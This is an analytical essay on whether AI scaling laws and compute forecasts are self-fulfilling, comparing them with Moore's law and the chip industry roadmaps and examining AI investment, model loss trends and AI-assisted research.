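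With new technologies, people usually act on a promise rather than a formula. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study how technologies develop, described in the 1990s how a promise turns into a requirement. Researchers say a technology will soon be able to do something, and sponsors fund them to pursue it. Once enough people accept the promise, the researchers have to deliver, and competitors cannot safely ignore it. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, finds a similar cycle in AI. Research claims, funding and media coverage reinforce one another, and funders who want quick returns reward exaggeration. The claims in such a cycle can get well ahead of the technology. Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015 and then had to qualify the claim repeatedly, despite heavy investment in the field.

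### Prophecy, recipe, target and shared expectation

A self-fulfilling prophecy, as defined above, comes true because people believe it, and at least some of them don't realise this. A recipe is a relation that a builder can use to work out which inputs will produce a wanted result. Someone who sets a target commits to reaching a result. If they miss it, they have failed, but they haven't necessarily said anything false. Firms coordinate on a shared expectation when each firm acts on it because it expects the others to do so, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road.

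One way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if nobody believed the statement.

| Case | If nobody believed it | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | The same rain would fall, on more people without umbrellas | Ordinary prediction |
| Rumour that a sound bank will fail | The bank would probably survive | Self-fulfilling prophecy |
| Cake recipe | Nobody would bake the cake, but the recipe would still work | Recipe |
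| Industry roadmap | Firms would plan for different dates, and some would not be ready for the others | Target and shared expectation |
| Carbon dioxide record | Past readings would be the same | Measurement |

A projection of future carbon dioxide levels, unlike a record of past levels, can affect the levels it describes, because governments that believe it may cut emissions. Any such effect would more likely make the projection self-defeating than self-fulfilling.

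A scaling law describes how a model's loss depends on the resources used to train it. If every investor lost faith in scaling tomorrow, a training run of 10^25 FLOP with the same method and text would still reach about the same loss. Belief affects how many runs developers carry out and how large they make them. Acting on a scaling law doesn't make it true. Developers built models like Gopher in line with the 2020 advice to favour model size over more training text, but the smaller Chinchilla, trained on more text with about the same compute, did better.

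Belief may still influence the recipe over longer periods. Developers who expect one method to scale will concentrate their research on it, which can lower its loss curve while rival methods get little attention. The favoured method then looks better partly because people expected it to. But developers still have to find real improvements, and their belief does not guarantee that they will.

A forecast that training compute will grow fivefold next year can help bring about that growth, because the growth consists of purchases that people have yet to make. If companies believe the forecast, a chip maker can expand its factories, an electricity company can plan new supply, and a developer can raise money to keep up with its rivals. Each of these decisions makes the others more sensible. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*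 that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed development up, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. They compare this with Moore's law, which the chip industry turned into a shared roadmap.

The compute forecast is best described as a shared expectation that coordinates firms, and it is also weakly self-fulfilling in Kopec's sense. If a company has announced how much compute it will buy, its own part of the forecast is also a target. Calling the whole forecast a prophecy like the bank rumour goes too far, because nobody has shown that it would be false if people didn't believe it, and most people who set the budgets presumably know that the trend depends on budgets. An investor is closer to the rumour-monger if they mistake the growth of compute for a law of nature, buy shares because of it, and then cite the resulting growth as confirmation.

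Making the forecast conditional, as in "if investment follows this path, compute will grow this much", removes most of the problem, because whether the forecast is true then depends on what a given sum will buy. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because decision-makers need to know how their own choices would change the result.

A forecast of the capability trend combines both kinds of claim, because the amount of compute depends on people's expectations while its effect on capability depends on the technology.

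### How much belief can add

An invented toy model can separate these two parts. Let p be the gain in AI capability that people forecast for the coming year, and let g be the growth in investment. Investment grows by one unit even if nobody expects a gain, and by more if they do:

g = 1 + rp

Here r measures how strongly investors respond to the forecast. AI developers' actual gain is ag, where g is investment growth and a is the gain per unit of that growth. The units are arbitrary. After each year, forecasters use that year's actual gain as their forecast for the next.

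Suppose that a is 0.5 and r is 1. If nobody expects any gain at first, investment grows by 1 and the gain is 0.5. If forecasters then predict 0.5, investment grows by 1.5 and the gain is 0.75. The next gains are 0.875 and about 0.94, and they eventually settle at 1, twice the gain when nobody expected any. If forecasters instead start by predicting 3, the gains are 2, 1.5 and 1.25 before also settling at 1. In this model, an exaggerated forecast speeds up progress only temporarily, because forecasters correct themselves.

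The forecast settles where it equals the gain it brings about, at

p = a / (1 − ar)

which has the same form as the stable forecast for the coin. If each unit of investment growth yields only 0.1, the gain settles at 0.11, so belief adds almost nothing. If a is 0, the gain is 0 from the first year, however much investors spend. Belief multiplies real returns but cannot replace them.

Once the gain settles, the share of it that comes from belief is ar, which is half in the first example and a tenth in the second. If ar reaches 1, the gain never settles, and in practice growth would continue until money, chips or electricity ran short. If forecasts alarm people into restricting investment, r is negative. With a at 0.5 and r at −1, the gain settles at about 0.33, below the 0.5 that developers would have achieved without a forecast.

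The model generously assumes that forecasters learn each year what the technology really delivered. Ponzi's investors judged his scheme by the cash they received, which came from new deposits, so their returns looked excellent even though *a* was zero. AI investors who judged progress only by rising share prices could make the same mistake for some time. The model also holds *a* fixed, whereas under a scaling law each equal reduction in loss costs more than the last.

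Gains alone cannot show how much belief contributed to them. A steady gain of 1 fits the first example, where a is 0.5 and r is 1, but it also fits a case where a is 1 and investors ignore forecasts. Investment figures would distinguish the two, because investment grows by 2 a year in the first case and by 1 in the second. For loss, developers can estimate something like a from a scaling law. Estimating r requires evidence about why companies and their backers spent what they did.

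## How Moore's law became a target for the chip industry

Moore's law is usually stated as a forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will double about every two years. It is the best-known case of an industry acting on a forecast about its own progress, so it is a natural test of how far believing a forecast can make it come true. Chip firms turned the forecast into a shared timetable, but only after chips had been improving at roughly that rate for more than twenty years. Even with the timetable, firms could not keep up the pace once further shrinking became too difficult and expensive.

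### An observation about costs

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published the first version of Moore's law in April 1965. His argument was economic. Putting more components on a chip spread its cost over more of them, but it also made the chip more likely to contain a flaw that ruined it. In any given year, therefore, a certain number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component. From a handful of data points, Moore saw that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected the doubling to continue until 1975, which would take the number from about 64 to 65,000.

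In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, the economist Flamm (2004) points out that this forecast did not rely on smaller components, because Moore thought existing manufacturing methods were precise enough. Manufacturers shrank them anyway. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, divided the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since about 1960 into three factors. Finer patterns had packed components 32 times more densely, chips had become 20 times larger, and he attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design. He thought designers had nearly run out of ways to save space, so he forecast that doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade.

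The slowdown came sooner than that. Mollick (2006), a management researcher, explains that Moore had counted on a new kind of memory chip, which failed because it was too sensitive to natural background radiation. Moore told Mollick he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around" the 1975 forecast. The popular version of the law, in which the count doubles every 18 months, came from ordinary memory chips, whose capacity was quadrupling every three years. Mollick argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it as the industry changed.

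If Moore was right that his second forecast received little attention, belief in his law probably contributed little to the progress of the 1970s.

### How competition enforced the pace

Competition between American and Japanese memory chip makers gave firms a reason to keep to a schedule. Each firm's cost per chip fell quickly as it made more, so the first firms to sell a new generation could cut their prices early. Latecomers had to match those prices while their own costs were still high.

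American firms learned this with the "64K" generation of memory chips, which stored about 64,000 binary digits each. They tried to introduce advanced methods that would also serve for the next generation, and ran into technical trouble. Japanese firms improved their previous design instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they controlled three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Mollick argues that, before foreign competition, the American delays would simply have postponed the whole generation and slowed the trend. Firms could now lose their market by falling behind the usual pace or by attempting too big a jump.

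Flamm suggests that Moore's law was a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism" through the 1980s. Firms planned around its timetable because they expected their competitors to meet it. If everyone had gone more slowly, that pace would probably not have been the most profitable.

Moore himself came to a similar view, saying that once something like this is established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Schaller, 1996, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*). He explained that an industry association published a roadmap with a new generation every three years, and everyone knew that a firm would fall behind if it did not keep to that schedule. According to van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore remarked years later that the law had "almost" driven the industry instead of just recording its progress.

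The computer scientist Carver Mead, who made some of the first calculations of how far transistors (the electronic switches on a chip) could shrink, emphasized belief even more. He told an audience in 1992 that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". But he also said that some engineers then did the calculations, found that the trend could continue, and so gave other people a reason to believe it. If the calculations had shown that it couldn't, the belief would presumably have faded.

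Moore and Mead knew the industry from the inside, but their recollections do not show how fast chips would have improved if nobody had heard of Moore's law. Schaller interviewed both men and still drew no firm conclusion about what caused the trend.

### A shared timetable

The US government helped turn this informal expectation into a formal plan. In 1987 a Defense Department advisory board warned that the decline of American chip makers might threaten national security. The government then agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip firms with a budget of $200 million a year. SEMATECH's early planning drew on industry workshops held in 1987 and 1988. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* reports that participants called for a hundredfold reduction in defect density for the generation of chips with half-micrometre features.

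The Semiconductor Industry Association coordinated the first national roadmap in 1992 and further editions in 1994 and 1997. Schaller quotes the 1994 edition as calling the continuation of Moore's law a "central assumption". In 1999 the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with sponsors in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. The 2001 edition covered the next 15 years.

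The roadmaps divided progress into "technology nodes", or generations of manufacturing technology. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2003) defines a node as a reduction of the smallest features to about 0.7 times their previous size. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each component takes up about half the area, and twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.

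Moving to a new node requires new materials and new machines to print, etch and measure circuit patterns on silicon. Many companies supply these, and each has to start work years in advance. A toolmaker that finishes too early has paid for a machine nobody can use yet, while one that finishes late can hold up everyone else. A published date gave all of them the same deadline. Committees of chip makers, suppliers and researchers then worked out what each node would need and identified possible "showstoppers", problems that would delay the whole generation unless solved. Firms and research consortia could fund work on those problems first.

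Such cooperation among competitors might have raised legal problems, but a 1984 law partly exempted registered research consortia from American antitrust rules. The firms coordinated their research but not their investments in factories. When an economist asked why at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), George Scalise of the industry association answered that manufacturing had so far been one of the ways they competed.

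The industry did not always meet the roadmap's dates. Chips are made on silicon discs called wafers, and the industry planned to move from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300-millimetre ones. At the same symposium, David Mowery said that some toolmakers had timed their new equipment by the roadmap and had borne the cost of developing it too soon, because chip makers moved later than expected. Scalise blamed the delay on economic conditions, including the industry's own cycle of booms and slumps. Mowery added that a consensus can also suppress less orthodox technical ideas.

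### Racing the roadmap

Until the mid-1990s a new node arrived about every three years. The interval then fell to two years, although two of the three roadmaps had set it at three. The dates below come from Flamm and from a talk by SEMATECH's Bill Spencer in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). The planned date for the last node assumes a three-year interval after 1999.

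| Node | Roadmap edition | Planned | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1994 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 1997 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres | 1999 | 2002 | 2001 |

*1999 ITRS* (Burggraaf, 2000) describes the return to a three-year cycle as one of the main changes in the 1999 edition, but chip firms ignored the change.

Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the United States on the international roadmap committee, called the two-year cycle "purely competitive". He thought the roadmap might have encouraged it by putting "a stake in the ground" that firms could try to pass. He also said the industry could not develop a new generation in much less than two years. Spencer was less sure why the cycle had changed. As far as he could tell, a group of companies had discussed a two-year cycle and decided that it was possible and therefore desirable. The change put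 heavy pressure on equipment suppliers, who now had to produce a new generation of tools every two years.

In 1992, before the technology cycle sped up, the SEMATECH consortium adopted a long-range plan to shorten the time between new technologies. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, concludes that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in speeding up the cycle for more than a decade. His earlier paper is more cautious. Korean and Taiwanese firms were becoming serious competitors at the same time, which gave American firms a reason to speed up anyway. He also thought it might be impossible to separate the practical effect of coordination from the effect of announcing it, which gave suppliers a credible reason to expect a faster cycle.

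Intel had its own reason to speed up, apart from the roadmap. It had left the memory business in 1985 and fallen behind in manufacturing. According to Flamm's figures, it adopted the 800-nanometre node in 1991, three years after the memory makers. It then moved to a new node every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and caught up in 1997.

The evidence therefore only partly supports Doering's explanation. He was well placed to know, but nobody has compared this industry with a similar one that had no roadmap. The failed forecasts of 1994 and 1999 are perhaps more informative, because their slower schedules should have held if belief in the published dates had set the pace. Firms seem to have treated each date as the latest they could safely be ready, and tried to beat it. If so, the general expectation of rapid progress was self-fulfilling, even though the roadmaps' specific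 dates were partly self-defeating.

### How much belief explains

Keeping up the pace took more and more researchers and money. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the density of chips every two years required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes the figure from an early version of their study. According to Schaller, the cost of a new factory rose from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995, after adjusting for inflation.

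Belief in Moore's law may have helped sustain the trend by leading firms to keep paying these rising costs. The number of components per chip grew steadily, so that figure alone would not have shown how much harder each step had become.

The trend may also have depended more on production than on the calendar. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles:

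c = B · x^(−w)

Here c is the cost of one unit, x is the total number of units produced so far, and B and w are constants. If production grows exponentially, the cost also falls exponentially over time, so the curve looks like Moore's law. For example, if each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and nobody could tell from the curve whether time or production was responsible. The two rules give different predictions only if the growth of production changes. If production started to take four years to double, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall every four years, while extending the old trend would still predict one every two years.

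Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law with a simple trend over time, using historical data for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, because production of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially. Most of the technologies were very different from computer chips, yet steady exponential improvement was common among them. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that an industry was aiming at a target.

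Hernandez and Brown found another such curve in AI. They measured how much compute researchers needed to train an image-recognition model to the level of AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. By 2019 researchers needed one forty-fourth as much, a halving about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown calculated this afterwards by testing existing models, so researchers could hardly have been following the curve as a schedule.

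Producing more of a product may make it cheaper, but people also buy more when prices fall, and Wright's law does not separate the two effects. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) tried to separate them using American production in the Second World War, when the military ordered ships, aircraft and weapons to meet the needs of the war and not because their prices had fallen. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and the other half to improvement that would have come with time anyway. If chips behaved similarly, an expectation that led firms to build and sell more of them would have caused only part of the fall in their cost. Chips may well have behaved differently, since a new node changes the product as well as its cost.

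Firms could pay for the next factory only if customers bought the chips from the last one, and a roadmap could not have created that demand. Software helped to create it. Schaller cites a count by Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, which showed that Word had grown from 27,000 lines of code in its first version to about two million. Myhrvold thought that software's growing need for computing power was why a market for faster processors existed. Intel also promoted uses such as video conferencing because they needed faster chips. Later, demand came from phones. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, and notes that companies originally built much of it so that people could send messages and use social media.

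Expectations did not prevent the slowdown. Intel had decades of experience, a strong competitive motive and a public commitment to its two-year cycle, which it named "tick-tock" in 2007 and used in its marketing. Even so, Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014, when Intel introduced its 14-nanometre node. Intel did not expect to sell chips from the next node before late 2018, and its 2016 annual report acknowledged that tick-tock was over. One problem was that larger wafers, which had periodically brought down the cost of processing silicon, did not arrive when the industry expected them. In 2005 Intel had foreseen 450-millimetre wafers by the 22-nanometre node, but it reached that node in 2012 without them.

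The roadmap lost its purpose at about the same time. Intel and other firms reportedly left it around 2012. Volunteers kept working on it, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes its researchers' role in the 2013 edition. The final edition came out in 2016, and a successor project covered computing more broadly, beyond shrinking transistors.

### Moore's law and scaling laws

Moore's law includes dates, so a toolmaker in 1994 could look up when its customers would want equipment for the next node. An AI developer has to decide for itself how soon to buy more compute, because AI scaling laws don't include dates.

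Chip engineers also had relations that did not depend on dates. Doering described how transistors change as they shrink. For example, smaller transistors switch faster, but the wires that connect them do not speed up in the same way. In any year, a firm can use these relations to work out what it would gain from a smaller transistor. That makes them closer to a scaling law than Moore's law, which corresponds to the compute trend. If chip firms had stopped investing in 1985, Moore's law would have failed, but the relation between a transistor's size and its speed would have stayed the same.

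Flamm wrote in 2004 that there was "nothing inevitable about Moore's Law" and no physical reason for it. He was right about the timetable, but Moore pointed out that smaller components were faster, cheaper and more reliable, and used less power, so engineers rarely had to trade one advantage for another. The industry discovered this property of silicon and could not have created it by believing in Moore's law. AI developers have been similarly fortunate that loss falls so predictably as they add compute.

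The chip roadmap was also public, and firms across the industry helped write it. AI developers, by contrast, fit scaling laws to their own training runs and use the results to compete with one another. Kaplan and colleagues published their formula in 2020, but companies now disclose much less. Chip makers and electricity companies have no common timetable showing how much compute all the developers together will want in a given year, so they have to rely on orders, company announcements and outside estimates.

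This makes AI more like the memory-chip market of about 1980 than the chip industry of the roadmap years. Memory makers had no formal timetable then, but they kept up the pace because they expected to lose customers if they didn't. AI developers could sustain a trend in the same way. A shared roadmap would not necessarily slow them down, since chip firms ignored the slower schedule of 1999 even though their own industry had published it.

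The two trends also differ greatly in speed. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Doubling every two years would have produced an eightfold increase over that period. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 had to come mainly from developers spending more and running more chips at once.

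## Whether scaling laws have driven AI investment

Training compute has grown mainly because developers have spent more on it, and scaling laws gave them a reason to expect better models in return. But they might have bought the same chips anyway and used the laws only to plan the details. Evidence of what developers built after each new result, and of when their spending rose, helps distinguish these possibilities.

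### From the 2020 formula to GPT-4

OpenAI published its scaling law in January 2020 and GPT-3 in May. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and several colleagues worked on both. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, but OpenAI trained it on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), cited the scaling law as the basis for training much larger models on much less text than usual. It also reported that the loss kept following a power law over another hundredfold increase in compute.

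The law clearly shaped GPT-3, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI would have trained such an expensive model without it. In March 2019, ten months before the scaling paper appeared, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm because it expected to need billions of dollars, much of it for computing. But its staff may have been acting on the pattern before they published it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019.

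The Chinchilla result of March 2022 is a cleaner test, because it changed the advice to developers without changing their budgets. If they were following the law, they should have started to use far more training text per parameter. The table compares large models from before and after the result, including Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing, Google's PaLM and two of Meta's Llama models.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
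|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing | 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Llama | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

PaLM came out within days of the Chinchilla paper, too late for Google to redesign it in response. Meta's first Llama then used almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters. Llama 3.1 is an especially clear example of engineers following a scaling law. Meta's researchers fitted their own law to small runs of up to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated it to their full budget of 3.8 × 10^25. They calculated an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which is very close to what they built.

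OpenAI used a scaling law differently for GPT-4, to check that the training run was going to plan. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's internal code, and the prediction was accurate. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A company can more easily commit that much money if it knows roughly what loss to expect and its engineers can treat any departure from the curve as a sign that something has broken. OpenAI still could not predict every ability this way, and the curve did not predict how many people would pay to use the model.

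### What developers told investors

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that developers can apparently spend any amount and get predictable gains. On a logarithmic scale, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion brings the same gain as raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion. Such diminishing returns would normally be a reason to stop, but Altman argued that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

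Research on scaling supports the claim that gains are predictable, at least for loss. Altman's argument depends mostly on the claim about economic value, which is his own judgement.

Anthropic had combined technical and commercial claims in a similar way two years earlier. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the company was pitching investors on a model ten times as capable as the best of the day, which it said would need about 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion of spending over 18 months. Anthropic also predicted in the pitch that whoever trained the best models of 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A developer can derive the estimate of what the model would need partly from a scaling law. The prediction about catching up appeals to rivalry, and it would have given investors a reason to hurry even if the returns to compute had been much less certain.

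By late 2024 newspapers were reporting that larger pretraining runs had started to yield disappointing gains. Jensen Huang, who heads the dominant AI chipmaker, Nvidia, told investors that pretraining was still scaling, although he called the relationship "an empirical law, not a fundamental physical law". He added that developers had found two more uses for compute, reinforcement learning and letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and Nvidia would sell chips for all three.

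In its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic pointed investors to a source of progress other than growth in compute. The company stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold requires Anthropic's models to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute.

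Bengio and colleagues found that developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major decisions. These examples support that finding, but people raising money or selling chips choose the arguments they expect to work. We can't tell from a pitch which of its arguments persuaded anyone.

### When the spending rose

Nvidia's sales to data centres roughly measure how much the industry spends on AI chips. The company's financial year ends in late January, so each row covers most of the previous calendar year.

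| Year ending January | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.6 billion | 58% |
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | 41% |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | 217% |
| 2025 | $115.2 billion | 142% |
| 2026 | about $194 billion | 68% |

Sales tripled in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and showed that millions of people wanted to use a language model. By then, investors had been able to read about the 2020 scaling law for almost three years. If the law had persuaded them by itself, sales should have jumped in 2021 or 2022.

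The law may still have had a large indirect effect. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3, and OpenAI had used the law to help design GPT-3. If OpenAI had waited several years to build a model of that size, ChatGPT, the product that convinced investors, would presumably have arrived later too.

Spending has kept rising since. In early 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, much of it for AI data centres. The computing for a single leading training run costs about $500 million, roughly a thousandth of the three companies' combined total of around $500 billion.

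The comparison is crude, since companies train many models and use their data centres for years, but most of the money evidently does not go into the large pretraining runs that the 2020 and 2022 laws describe. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including roughly $2 billion to serve customers. Most of the remaining $5 billion paid for experiments and other research rather than final training runs for released models. A developer can use scaling laws to plan some of those experiments, but it decides how many chips it needs to serve customers by estimating how many customers it will have.

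### Other reasons to spend

Training compute was already growing quickly before 2020. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis, found that compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. Growth since 2020 has been slower, at about fivefold a year. A longer Epoch AI series, covering 2010 to 2024, shows growth of four to five times a year throughout. None of these figures shows a sustained acceleration after the law came out.

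This is good evidence against the simplest causal explanation, but it does not rule out a large effect. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards, and a laboratory could use a thousand times as much computing power without raising much money. By 2020, multiplying computing power a few more times would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so growth might well have slowed much more than it did if developers had had no idea what the money would get them. The scaling law may have helped to keep an old trend going, much as chip makers' shared timetable did.

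Researchers had evidence that scale helped before OpenAI published its formula. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that error fell as a power law with more training data in translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image recognition. Others had seen larger models outperform smaller ones. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI mainly made the relationship more precise.

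Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in good part because of its rivalry with Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that Google's lead in training large models had made him "very, very worried". Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI the next month, half a year before the scaling law appeared. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, gave investors a similar reason in July 2024, saying that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of investing too much. A firm that fears losing its existing business to a competitor may spend heavily even if it doubts that the next model will repay the cost.

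Revenue has become a more direct reason to invest. When Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, it announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Investors could justify investing on those figures without relying on scaling laws. Chip supply limited how fast companies could act on any of these motives. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, Altman said the company had run out of chips and had to release the model in stages.

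### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reinforcement learning

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is perhaps the best test of whether developers keep scaling as long as loss keeps falling. Under the numbering convention Lockwood recorded, it represented a tenfold increase in scale over GPT-4, and the team considered the run a success by that measure.

GPT-4.5's published loss of 0.876 is only 3.7% below GPT-4's loss of about 0.91, whereas the 2020 exponent would give a fall of 11% for ten times the compute. This doesn't mean that the model missed OpenAI's forecast, because the company forecasts with a curve that is fitted to its own code and includes a floor on the loss. The change of tokenizer between the two models may also have hidden part of the improvement.

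Customers cared about things other than text prediction, such as price and performance on difficult problems. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Its reasoning model o1, already on sale, was better at many difficult problems. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks. Mowshowitz notes on Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. For about a year, then, OpenAI mostly sold models that were worse at predicting text than one it had already built.

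It and its competitors instead put much of their effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Raschka, who never thought pretraining had stopped improving, calls it "boring" next to the methods that were getting the attention. Capabilities improved faster during the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was an index of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task, which may be why progress on it did not speed up.

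Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much of this progress is unrelated to pretraining loss. The study used open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, so outsiders could measure each model's loss on the same text. Among models with equal loss, later ones scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, about half of recent progress would have happened without a fall in loss.

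The turn to reinforcement learning weakens the case that pretraining laws drove investment, but not the case that a more general belief in scaling did. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts showing that test scores rose steadily as it multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning. Developers responded by multiplying the compute again. They also spent so little on reinforcement learning at first that a tenfold increase was fairly cheap. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase is a much bigger decision.

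### The loss record that OpenAI published

OpenAI kept its loss figures private until November 2026. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He also described most other techniques as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. He thus still saw falling loss as the source of progress, although OpenAI's own loss had hardly changed in the previous three years.

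The record covers 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. In Cotra and Denain's fit, which excludes a further, unreleased model, the yearly fall steepens in February 2026 from about 0.022 to 0.156. This sevenfold increase is quite uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets a ratio anywhere from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

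Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because a steady percentage fall in loss gets smaller in absolute terms as the loss shrinks. If a developer started from GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99, multiplied its compute by five each year and improved at the rate of the 2020 exponent, its loss would fall by 0.077 in the first year, 0.071 in the second and 0.065 in the third. OpenAI's loss instead barely fell for three years and then dropped quickly.

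gw favours the explanation that OpenAI had a backlog of delayed pretraining improvements, which would fit both parts of that pattern. The evidence includes a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model code-named Spud was the result of two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in the line. The user estimates that the base model for GPT-6.2 came five or six months later. A very large run usually takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again.

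The average decline over the whole record fits this explanation fairly well. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or around 6% a year. Under the 2020 exponent, fivefold yearly growth in compute would lower the loss by about 8% a year. So the loss did not fall unusually fast over the four years, although the right exponent for OpenAI's code is unknown and better methods should also have contributed to the fall.

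Better methods probably contributed. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. This is compatible with a backlog of delayed improvements, since a company that postpones its large training runs can use all the methods it has found in the meantime in the next one.

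A more consequential possibility is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. Cotra summarises METR as finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

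Cotra calculated how much help researchers would need to double the pace of overall progress, which comes from more compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments, and if the two matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at around twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions.

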